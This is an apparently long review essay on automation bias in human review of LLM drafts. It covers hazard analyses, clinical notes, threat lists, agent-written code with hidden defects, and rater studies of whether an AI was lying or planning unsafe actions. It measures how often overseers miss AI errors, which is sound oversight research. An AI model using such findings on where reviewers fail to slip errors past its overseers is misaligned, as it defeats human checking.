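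These studies did not deliberately shorten the reading time, so the fairest comparison is with Siddique's 0.168, which leaves out the schedule. All the measured values are at least two and a half times that figure. Retention could still be lower in hazard analysis, because a missed cancer is usually on the film, while a reviewer has to find a missing hazard through memory, imagination or another document. The nearest evidence from engineering is *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), in which novices detected signs of poorly written requirements less accurately with ChatGPT's help. That result supports the direction of the effect but does not provide a value for retention in a hazard review.

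The next table shows the coverage of a reviewed draft under three values of retention, for an engineer who would find 85% alone.

| The draft covers | Retention 0.10 | Retention 0.46 | Retention 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68% | 79% | 89% |
| 75% | 77% | 85% | 92% |
| 84% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 97% |

With Siddique's retention, the reviewer adds so little that the final analysis is hardly better than the draft, so reviewing helps only if the AI is at least about as good as the engineer. A draft that contains 90% of the hazards is better than what the engineer would produce alone, even if the reviewer adds nothing. A less capable engineer, who finds 60% of hazards alone, would benefit even from the 65% draft, reaching 67% by reviewing it.

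*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* describes a similar case in medicine. Readers examined images from a swallowed camera with and without an AI that flagged possible lesions. They recorded 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with the AI and 86.4% without it, but when using the AI they found none that it had failed to flag. Losing the human search did little harm because the AI missed so few lesions.

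The evidence is too thin to support Siddique's conclusion that review after an AI draft probably makes most safety analyses worse today. Siddique argues that current LLMs fall well short of the coverage required, but single GPT-5 drafts covered between 73% and 86% of the known weaknesses in the VulnBank audit, with some below the 84% threshold and some above it. Coverage in a hazard analysis could be lower.

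### Hard hazards and wrong entries

In Siddique's formula, the hazards that a draft omits are no harder for a person to find than the ones it lists. However, mammogram readers working without a cancer-detection program found 90% of the cancers that the program had marked correctly, but only 46% of those it had missed. The program and the readers had trouble with many of the same cases.

This matters even if the engineer still finds 85% of hazards overall. Suppose the engineer would find 65% of the hazards the draft omits and about 96% of those it lists. Out of 100 hazards, the draft then supplies only about 3 that the engineer would have missed, instead of 10. To avoid a loss, the engineer would have to retain 0.88 of the normal search, which is more than reviewers retained in any of the experiments above.

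An older model avoids this assumption. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, calculate the chance that a person fails as

P(H fails) = P(H fails | M succeeds) × P(M succeeds) + P(H fails | M fails) × P(M fails)

where H is the human, M is the machine, and the vertical bar means "given that". They apply it separately to easy and difficult cases, because averages can hide where an aid makes a difference. In their illustrative example, 90% of cases are easy. Making the machine fail a tenth as often on those cases lowers the overall failure rate from 18.9% to only 18.7%, because people handle easy cases almost as well when the machine fails. The same improvement on the difficult tenth lowers it to 17.1%. A drafting tool that gets better at hazards every engineer knows would similarly add little.

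Strigini and colleagues also allow for people who fail when the machine is right, whereas Siddique assumes that a reviewer never deletes a real hazard. If the draft covers 90% of the hazards, wrongly deleting about one correct entry in 15 cancels the advantage of reviewing the draft over working alone.

The pump example shows how much else Siddique's measure leaves out. The draft lists 19 of the 22 real hazards, or 86%, which is just above the threshold. An engineer working alone would find 18.7 on average, and a reviewer of the draft would end up with 19.3, so using the draft comes out slightly better in the model. But the model also predicts that the reviewer will find, on average, only about 0.25 of the three missing hazards. The measure gives a lethal omission the same weight as a trivial one, and the result doesn't change if the reviewer corrects the severity of 2 for a repeated keystroke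 or removes the charging hazard.

Retention is also unlikely to stay fixed as engineers get used to a tool. Siddique suspects that the shadow is strong at first, weakens as engineers learn to compensate, and may return as they become complacent. In Lijo's model, where the reviewer decides how long to check, the outcome depends on how reliable the reviewer thinks the drafts are. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are lets through ten times as many, as long as errors are common enough that the reviewer still checks. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, this reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

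Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer checking financial briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. People may respond differently, but the experiment shows why a single retention value measured in the first month of use could be out of date by the thirtieth draft.

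### What an experiment would have to measure

Siddique's model is most useful for separating how much the draft covered from how much the reviewer added, since a finished hazard analysis doesn't show the difference. Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical even when one comes from a thorough human search and the other from a light edit of an AI's list. Siddique therefore wants assessors to ask which workflow produced each part of an analysis.

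To find out whether reviewing a draft improves coverage, an experiment needs these quantities:

- the share of real hazards that the draft lists;
- the share that engineers find from a blank page, counted separately for hazards the draft lists and hazards it omits;
- the share of the omitted hazards that comparable engineers find when reviewing the draft;
- the share of sound entries that those reviewers delete.

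The researchers can calculate retention directly by dividing the share of omitted hazards that reviewers find by the share that the blank-page group finds. Counting the false entries and wrong ratings that remain after review would fill the largest gap in the model. To separate Siddique's four mechanisms, the researchers would also have to record how long reviewers spend looking beyond the list, count the extra hazards reviewers think of but leave out, and vary the time allowed. Framing would be the hardest to isolate, because there is nothing to record when a hazard never comes to mind.

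Researchers can measure retention using only some omitted hazards that they know about, but to measure coverage they need the total number of real hazards, which nobody knows for a new product. Overlap between separate analyses can at least show when coverage is poor. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes three AI reviewers who together find 120 acceptable papers at an imaginary conference. Among the papers that the third reviewer missed, 30 were found only by the first, 30 only by the second, and 6 by both. If reviewers tend to find the same papers, all three must have missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150, so together they found no more than 44% of the acceptable papers. Three hazard analyses with as little overlap would rule out anything near the 85% coverage that Siddique assumes for a single engineer.

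## Trials of doctors reviewing LLM text that contained errors

Siddique's model requires data from trained professionals reviewing LLM text with known errors. Nobody has collected this data from safety engineers, but several hospitals have run similar studies on doctors. The doctors removed most of the facts that an LLM had invented, but in one trial they left uncorrected about three-quarters of the abbreviations that an LLM had expanded incorrectly. Researchers have hardly measured how often doctors add information missing from a draft.

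### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

The most tightly controlled of these studies took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. For each case, they could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation, conventional references, or both. A random half received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

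Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing which group had written them. The scoring scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the top diagnosis and sensible next steps. A physician who followed a wrong recommendation could therefore lose points on several of these criteria.

| Average score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
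|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The 14-point effect is a statistically adjusted estimate, so it differs from the raw gap of 11.6 points. The raw gap lies well inside the estimate's confidence interval.

Both figures probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they average over six cases and only three contained errors. If the physicians with flawed advice did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they must have scored about 62% on the flawed ones, a loss of 23 points. Some of them also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the rest were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 33 points on the flawed cases.

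But the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so the loss combines the harm of a wrong recommendation with the missing benefit of a right one, as it did for the radiologists who saw suggested mammogram scores. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two. There was also no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have helped a good deal, though a large effect remained after it.

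Consulting ChatGPT about a case also differs from reviewing a draft. A wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT counted against these physicians only if they wrote it into their own answers, whereas an engineer accepts a wrong severity rating by leaving it unchanged. Reviewers might accept more errors when doing so takes no action.

### Invented facts and wrong abbreviations

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a newer trial, in a paediatric emergency department, that used errors that arose naturally in an LLM's drafts. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight LLM on the hospital's own computers and then reviewed by a doctor. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had LLM drafts.

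The drafts contained 22 additions that the record did not support, and doctors removed 18 of them (82%). They also contained 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded into the wrong words, and doctors corrected six (27%). The doctors had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so most of the doctors were reading drafts before signing them.

Yesil's explanation is that doctors skim past a wrong expansion when it sounds plausible. The two kinds of error also call for different checks. An unsupported addition is a new claim, and a doctor who has just examined the child may remember that it never happened. A wrong expansion replaces the correct one. For example, the doctor might write "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, and the draft might say "bowel sounds normal". That is true of most children and fits a description of an examination, so the doctor can catch the mistake only by rereading the shorthand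 or remembering exactly what it meant.

This also explains how doctors could edit so many drafts and still miss most errors of one kind. A doctor who deletes an invented symptom, shortens a paragraph and corrects a follow-up date has read the draft, but can make all of those edits without comparing it with the original abbreviations.

Less worryingly, doctors may have noticed some of the wrong expansions and let them go because they didn't matter. The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records to be seriously consequential, and families in the two groups understood their documents about equally well. So the 27% catch rate applies to minor errors. Doctors might do better with a wrong expansion that could hurt the child, but this trial had no such errors.

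The counts are also small, and the 44 errors may not have been independent. If they were, the gap between 82% and 27% is too wide to put down to chance. But if the model repeatedly got the same abbreviation wrong, or the same doctor signed many of the drafts, 22 errors amount to far fewer than 22 separate tests.

Catch rates for natural errors are probably a little too high in any study, because someone has to find the errors in a draft before anyone can count how many the doctor corrected. An error subtle enough to get past that person probably got past the doctor too, and is never counted. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know where all of them are.

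Review has worked very well on an older kind of machine-written text. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors often alert the reader because the wrong word makes no sense in its sentence, while an LLM's mistakes usually come in sentences that make sense.

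### A splint that nobody applied

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at a large hospital in Seoul in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for the same 50 past cases twice. They first wrote all the notes themselves. After an hour's break, they received the cases again in a different order, with a draft from a small LLM already in the record for them to edit.

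The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This is consistent with experts catching more errors than novices, but it is only one error and one junior physician, so another fabrication could easily give a different result. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same patient earlier, which should have made the fabrication easier to notice.

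Six drafts left something out, and 21 of the 36 notes that physicians had written on their own for those cases lacked the same item. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items were not critical to safety. But the team had trained the model on the hospital's own discharge cases, so it may also have learned to leave out what the department usually leaves out, whether or not it matters.

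The other 15 of the 36 notes contained the item, so physicians working alone included it 42% of the time. Calculating retention for Siddique's model also requires knowing how often the same physicians put the item back when editing the draft. Song and colleagues checked the edited notes for the invented splint but compared the omissions only with the notes physicians wrote alone. The study produced 300 edited notes, so someone could still count how often physicians put the item back.

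The edited notes were closer in wording to the drafts than to the notes the same physicians had written by themselves. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, average similarity was 0.83 to the drafts and 0.69 to the physicians' own notes. Some of this difference is unavoidable when people edit an existing text, and the edited notes were very similar in meaning to both. For one of the six physicians, the edited notes were about as close in wording to the physician's own notes as to the drafts.

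### When review improved the draft

Doctors' review clearly improved an LLM's drafts in a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 21 doctors in the eye department, of whom 17 took part. Each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. Eight edited drafts that an LLM had produced by extracting facts from the record and placing them in a template, and nine filled in the same templates unaided. Eye specialists then rated all the documents, including the unedited drafts, without knowing who or what had written them.

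The Kyoto ratings look quite different from those in Seoul, where three independent emergency physicians also compared all three versions.

| Document and scale | Doctor alone | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto discharge summary, overall quality (0–10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Kyoto referral letter, overall quality (0–10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Seoul discharge note, completeness (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
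| Seoul discharge note, correctness (1–5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Seoul discharge note, conciseness (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

In the Kyoto trial, the LLM drafts were worse than what doctors wrote alone, but the edited drafts were better than either. In the Seoul trial, the unedited drafts were already more complete and correct than the physicians' own notes. Editing made them more concise but slightly less complete and correct.

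The most likely reason is that reviewers find plenty to fix in a poor draft but have more chances to delete something true from a good one. The time doctors spent also differed. Doctors in Kyoto took about six and a half minutes to produce a summary from a draft, by the trial's model, and the referral letters took between three and four minutes. The median in Seoul was 32 seconds. A doctor can notice a splint that nobody applied in that time, but can hardly search the record for what the draft missed.

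The small losses in the Seoul trial are weak evidence that review does harm. The raters saw each unedited draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and may have recognised it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each draft, the edited notes were still more concise, but the other differences were no longer significant. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement).

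Another Seoul result, which may matter more for engineers, is that edited notes were more useful than unedited drafts when emergency physicians had handled the patient alone, but less useful when other specialists had also seen the patient. Physicians may have improved the parts they understood and trimmed specialist details they thought unnecessary. A safety engineer editing the wireless entries in an insulin pump draft could make the same mistake.

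In the Kyoto study, a single specialist rated all the versions of each case, so the level of agreement between specialists is unknown. After Takayama and colleagues adjusted for each doctor writing several documents, only the referral letters were significantly better than those from doctors working alone. The researchers neither planted errors nor counted how many the doctors corrected. A doctor could raise the overall score by improving the language while leaving a wrong dose in place.

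### Why edit counts are a poor measure of review

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that NYU Langone Health in New York tried an AI tool on 100 general medicine admissions to summarise each patient's stay. Residents, who are doctors still in training, edited less of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, even though senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Hospitals often judge whether doctors are reviewing AI drafts by how much they edit, but in this trial the amount of editing did not reflect how many inaccuracies were flagged.

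If residents had edited in response to errors, the summaries with more errors would have received more edits. William Small, who led the study, warns that AI output can persuade clinicians that it is correct. The senior physicians also rated the AI's drafts as more complete, and about as concise and cohesive, so residents may have had less reason to edit them. Both explanations are probably partly right. The published account does not give the number of errors that residents corrected, and without it there is no way to tell how much automation bias contributed.

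NYU Langone has since linked every fact in a summary to the clinical note it came from. This makes the summary's contents easier to verify, but it provides no links for facts the summary leaves out.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, note that a low edit rate can mean a good draft, a superficial review or automation bias. They also describe a pilot in which an AI listened to appointments and drafted 356 notes. Reviewers found that 18% of the notes had omissions, 11.5% had invented content, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if uncorrected. At that rate, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would encounter about one dangerous error a day. Clinicians edited a median of 9% of the text, but this figure doesn't show whether they corrected the dangerous errors.

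High edit rates are also hard to interpret, because they don't distinguish edits that protect patients from changes to layout or style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians correcting names, drug doses and details of tests, but also turning long paragraphs into bullet lists, moving a patient's surgical history under its proper heading and cutting repeated boilerplate. In the paediatric trial, 83% of drafts received at least one edit, yet 73% of the wrong abbreviations remained.

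Edit counts are also common in research on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports that clinicians almost always needed to edit them before sending. Common measures were message length and the distance between the draft and the final message. These measures leave out drafts that clinicians never used. In one five-week pilot that Wang and Wang describe, clinicians used the AI's draft for only 20% of their replies. Discarding a bad draft and writing a new reply may be the best form of review, but studies that measure edits only in sent drafts don't record it.

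The amount of editing would also be a poor measure of how many errors a reviewer caught in the pump's risk assessment. An engineer could reword 15 of the 20 entries and still leave in the charging hazard and both wrong ratings, while a colleague could correct all three errors by deleting one row and changing two digits. Counting the errors each engineer caught requires knowing what was wrong with the draft and comparing it with the signed version, as in the paediatric trial.

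### A patient's chart and a hazard list

A discharge note describes past events, and the patient's chart records many of them. Doctors can therefore delete anything in a draft that the chart does not support. The same rule would remove the pump's charging hazard, which the drawings contradict.

Deleting every unsupported entry would be a bad rule for the rest of the list, however, because it would remove real hazards along with false ones. A hazard analysis covers what could happen, which may include events that no document mentions, such as a user dropping the pump in the bath. An engineer who knows this will hesitate to delete false entries too. The 82% catch rate for unsupported additions is therefore a reasonable guide only for false entries that contradict a document the engineer has at hand. It is probably too optimistic for false entries that merely sound unlikely.

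No doctor in these studies had to correct a severity or likelihood score. The wrong severity of 2 for a repeated keystroke, like a wrong abbreviation, fills a required space and so doesn't look out of place. But there is no shorthand to show what the number should have been. The engineer has to weigh clinical evidence about insulin overdose, much as Qazi's physicians had to weigh symptoms, but those physicians were working in their own profession on cases with an agreed answer. On this evidence, reviewers would leave many wrong ratings uncorrected, although we can't estimate a percentage from the medical figures.

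Errors were also unusually frequent in the Pakistani trial, where half of the cases in one group came with wrong advice. The Seoul drafts had one fabrication per 50 drafts. That rate is closer to what reviewers of good LLM drafts will face, but a study with so few errors needs thousands of documents to measure reliably how often reviewers catch them.

The biggest gap in the medical evidence concerns omissions, which are common in LLM summaries. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) report on GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of these summaries, 10% contained inaccurate statements, 42% contained invented ones, and 47% left out clinically relevant information, even though the model had the records to work from. GPT-4 is an old model, and most of the errors had little potential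 for harm.

*For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot, too. But a doctor with enough time can at least check each line of the chart against the draft. The pump engineer can do the same with complaint files and FDA guidance, but those sources describe other products and problems people have already reported.

Of these trials, Qazi's came closest to having doctors look for a missing hazard, because a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis had to come up with the right one. But the physicians knew that every case had a diagnosis to find, while an engineer who has corrected all 20 lines of the pump draft has no such reason to keep looking.

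## Experiments on checking threats, code and AI answers

The tasks in three other experiments were closer to an engineer's review than those in the medical trials, but the reviewers were less expert. Students separated real security threats from false ones, programmers checked code written by an AI agent, and paid online raters judged AI answers and plans, some of them dangerous.

Students with AI advice accepted more false threats than students without it, and raters with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors. Programmers missed most of the hidden defects but usually felt confident. Much of this harm did not show up in overall accuracy scores.

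### Real and false security threats

Security teams spend a lot of time deciding which entries on a threat list are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, planned an experiment to test whether LLM advice helps practitioners do this. They published the design before collecting the main data and piloted it on 41 master's students in computer science, who had four and a half hours of training.

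Each student read about two routine software jobs: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Each job came with five real threats and five that the researchers had invented. Some students also had a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. Some had to ask GPT-3.5 about the threats. The students then selected the threats they considered realistic and briefly justified each choice.

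| Material besides the description | Real threats accepted, of 10 | False threats accepted, of 10 | Correct verdicts, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| LLM advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| LLM advice and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column adds the real threats that students accepted to the false ones they rejected. Students with only LLM advice scored about the same as students with no extra material, but they made different mistakes. They rejected 53% of the false threats, compared with 69% for students with no extra material, but wrongly rejected only 0.6 real threats on average, compared with 2.6.

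A safety engineer might reasonably accept that trade-off, because deleting a real hazard is usually worse than keeping a false one. But students who had both the LLM and the diagram accepted 81% of the real threats and 74% of the false ones, so they could barely tell them apart.

Students with the LLM also accepted more threats overall, 14 to 16 of the 20 on average, while students without it accepted about ten. Mbaka and Tuma report that every student with the LLM took its first answer, but not how often that answer was wrong, so readers can't tell from the pilot which students followed bad advice and which misunderstood good advice.

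The increase is more surprising because participants had to justify each threat they selected, which made accepting a threat more work than rejecting one. An LLM may have made the justifications easier to write, though. In a review of the insulin pump draft, rejecting an entry is more work than accepting one, because accepting takes no effort.

Each group had about ten students, so some of these differences could be due to chance, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. Some of the false threats may also have been debatable. In one, an attacker without an account submits code to the repository. Mbaka and Tuma count this as false because GitHub lets owners set rules that protect their code, but owners have to switch those rules on. A student who judged the threat real because an owner might not have done so would have lost a mark.

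Mbaka and Tuma conclude that the diagram made no real difference. Their figures are less clear, since students with a diagram accepted fewer real threats, with a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A larger experiment without AI, reported in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), supports their conclusion better. In it, 98 students in two countries judged a list of real and fabricated threats. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, they rated the data flow diagram as more useful. It had no significant effect on how well they judged the threats.

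So reviewers can feel helped by an extra document without getting better at spotting false entries. A document can still help if it contains the information needed to check an entry. The pump's drawings are enough to show the charging hazard, but a data-flow diagram would not show whether a repository's owner had turned on the protection rules.

The results of the full experiment are available only in outline, in slides from a talk in Venice, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025). The slides summarise a four-group experiment under the title "Less is more". They report that some extra material was no better than none, more was no better than some, and LLM advice and diagrams were equivalent. The slides contain no figures and don't describe the participants, and no full paper on the experiment has been found so far.

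An LLM assistant may change people's judgement even if they do no better with it. In the pilot, students with LLM advice and students with no aid had nearly the same total but made quite different errors. It is unclear from the slides whether this also happened in the larger experiment.

### Hidden defects in an agent's code

Code has an advantage over a threat list for testing reviewers, because anyone can run it to see whether it works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a hidden defect that the check did not catch.

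The researchers warned participants at the start that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result.

Dissanayake and colleagues then traced how far each review had got.

| Step | Hidden defects that reached it, of 71 |
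|---|---|
| The participant made a check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| It produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a check of this targeted kind, which brings the total to 28.

Of the 43 failures, 34 happened because the participant never produced evidence that could expose the defect. In six of these, the participant relied only on the required check. In 23, the participant did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In the other five, the participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there.

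One task was to add up a member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled amounts. The agent's code did not subtract refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and a careful test with a cancelled charge would not.

Skitka attributed commission errors mainly to people's failure to look for contrary evidence. Most of these participants did look, but in places where the defect could not show up. Of the very few who saw the evidence and failed to act on it, five misread it and four recognised the defect but failed to fix it. An engineer who asks the LLM to "double-check the severity scores" for the pump is making a generic check. Looking up what 11 units of insulin can do to someone who needs one unit could expose the wrong score.

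Participants had little idea which of their reviews had failed. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the hidden defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. One participant said of the test cases and the compulsory check, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

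Ratings of thoroughness were a little more informative. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, out of 5, for the one they fixed. But people who rated themselves as thorough in general did not check more than others, so a manager couldn't use such ratings to compare two engineers. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect could have made them feel more thorough.

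Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference doesn't show that slower reviewers find more defects, because some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the distinction between knowing a subject and being used to a tool, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

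Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but more of their checks were relevant, and they were better at recognising the defect when they saw evidence of it. The general warning at the start had not been enough. Seeing their own failures may have taught participants where to look, but so may practice with this kind of task. One participant also began to suspect "a trap in the questions", which engineers don't expect when reviewing ordinary drafts.

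Visible errors might also keep a reviewer alert, which matters if better models make fewer of them. In interviews before the main experiment, one person told Dissanayake's group that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, which is a weak test of this, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

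Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the extra care may fade quickly, but the figures don't quite fit that explanation. People who met the hidden defect before the round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If the failure had only stopped having an effect, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. That 9% comes from 11 tasks done by six people, and chance is at least as likely an explanation as fading care.

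The experiment had no group that checked code written by a human programmer, so we can't tell how many of the misses were due to automation. Some defects were hard to find. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the charges task and 8% of those in another. However, the work was easier than reviewing a hazard list in several ways. The task brief stated what the code should do, and participants could test an idea in seconds by running the code, whereas reviewers can't run a hazard list to check whether a hazard such as the hot car is missing.

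### Accuracy where the AI is wrong

In both the pilot study with students and the cockpit experiment, the harm did not show in the overall score. It can be revealed by measuring people's accuracy separately on the questions the AI got right and the questions it got wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) did this on an unusually large scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 35,613 judgements by 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions ranged from general knowledge to whether an AI was lying or planning something unsafe.

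Some raters worked unassisted, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from defaulting to its top answer. At least three raters judged each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

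Shi and colleagues define two conditional accuracies:

q₀ = P(people are right | the AI is wrong)

q₁ = P(people are right | the AI is right)

The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how often the AI is wrong and how often it is right, as in Strigini's formula for human failure.

| Questions | Share of all questions | Accuracy unassisted | Accuracy with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
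| AI right (q₁) | 65.3% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| AI wrong (q₀) | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The accuracies in the first row follow from the other published figures. With the candidate answers, people corrected the AI on about 220 fewer questions, but they gained almost as many correct answers on questions that the AI had got right. A company that looked only at the bottom row would miss both changes because they nearly cancel out.

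In another form of help, Google's Gemini divided each question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the general-knowledge questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so most people were reviewing a completed form, much like an engineer who receives a hazard worksheet with every cell filled.

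With either kind of help, raters kept a little over half of their normal ability to correct the AI (20.6 ÷ 36.7 = 0.56 and 21.8 ÷ 36.2 = 0.60). Students in the cockpit experiment and readers of mammograms kept a similar share of their ability to find what an aid had missed. This is some reason to take these values more seriously than the 0.10 in Siddique's main example, though the raters were correcting wrong answers rather than searching for omissions.

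The questions closest to hazard analysis asked whether detailed plans for AI agents acting in the physical world were safe. Unassisted groups missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% for groups with candidate answers and 15% for groups with Gemini's partly completed answers. People with help did better on the safe plans, which suggests that they had become more willing to call a plan safe. However, only 11 people provided the unassisted answers for this set, and they may have been unusually good at it.

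Giving people a choice of candidates, which could encourage them to think for themselves, seldom led them to the right answer when the model's first choice was wrong and the right answer was also in the list. Among people who chose a listed candidate in these cases, 11% picked the right one on a set of questions about lying and 16% on a set about which reply a person would prefer, both worse than picking at random. The raters didn't know which candidate the model preferred, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or whatever led the model to the wrong answer may also have misled people.

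The loss matters because people's independent judgement was useful. Unassisted groups' errors correlated less with either model's errors (about 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tested whether confidence could guide the choice between human and AI answers, using 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points lower than always using whichever source was better overall. As with the programmers, confidence was a poor guide to where the errors were.

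Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and can't establish that people were randomly assigned between the two, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. The raters were recruited online from a pool of people who do paid AI tasks and were not safety experts. Experts would probably correct more of an AI's errors, with or without help, but we can't tell from these data whether they would also keep a larger share of that ability when assisted.

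The researchers also sorted the questions using AI answers that were not exactly the ones people saw. Sonnet answered each question separately for the sorting, and on two sets of factual questions it could search the web while the assistant could not. A rater could therefore have received bad advice on a question counted as "AI right". The 20.6% figure is accuracy on questions that Sonnet tends to get wrong, which differs slightly from the share of bad advice that people rejected.

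Shi and colleagues chose questions that are difficult for AI models, so the AI was wrong about a third of the time. A good hazard draft would contain fewer errors, which would make the overall score an even worse measure of how well reviewers catch them. The pump draft contains 60 claims, 57 right and three wrong. Suppose that without the draft, an engineer would judge 51 of the 57 points and two of the three correctly, scoring 53 out of 60, or 88%. With the draft, the engineer agrees with 55 of the right claims but also accepts all three wrong ones. The score rises to 55 out of 60, or 92%, while the number of errors caught falls from two to none.

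Neither version of the score includes the three missing hazards, for which researchers would have to measure retention separately.

### Compared with a colleague's draft

People make many mistakes without AI. Shi's unassisted groups got 37.5% of the questions wrong, and Mbaka and Tuma's students without LLM advice accepted about a third of the false threats. A company deciding whether to let an LLM write the first draft therefore needs to know how many errors its engineers catch in a colleague's draft.

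Those students provide a rough catch rate for a human-written document, because the researchers wrote the threat list. Students without the LLM caught 65% to 69% of its false entries but also rejected 26% to 40% of the real ones. Deleting that many real hazards from a safety assessment would be dangerous, but engineers would probably review a colleague's list differently. Half of the students' list was false, and their task was to pick out the real threats. An engineer expects nearly all of a respected colleague's analysis to be right, and so may let more false entries through and delete fewer real ones.

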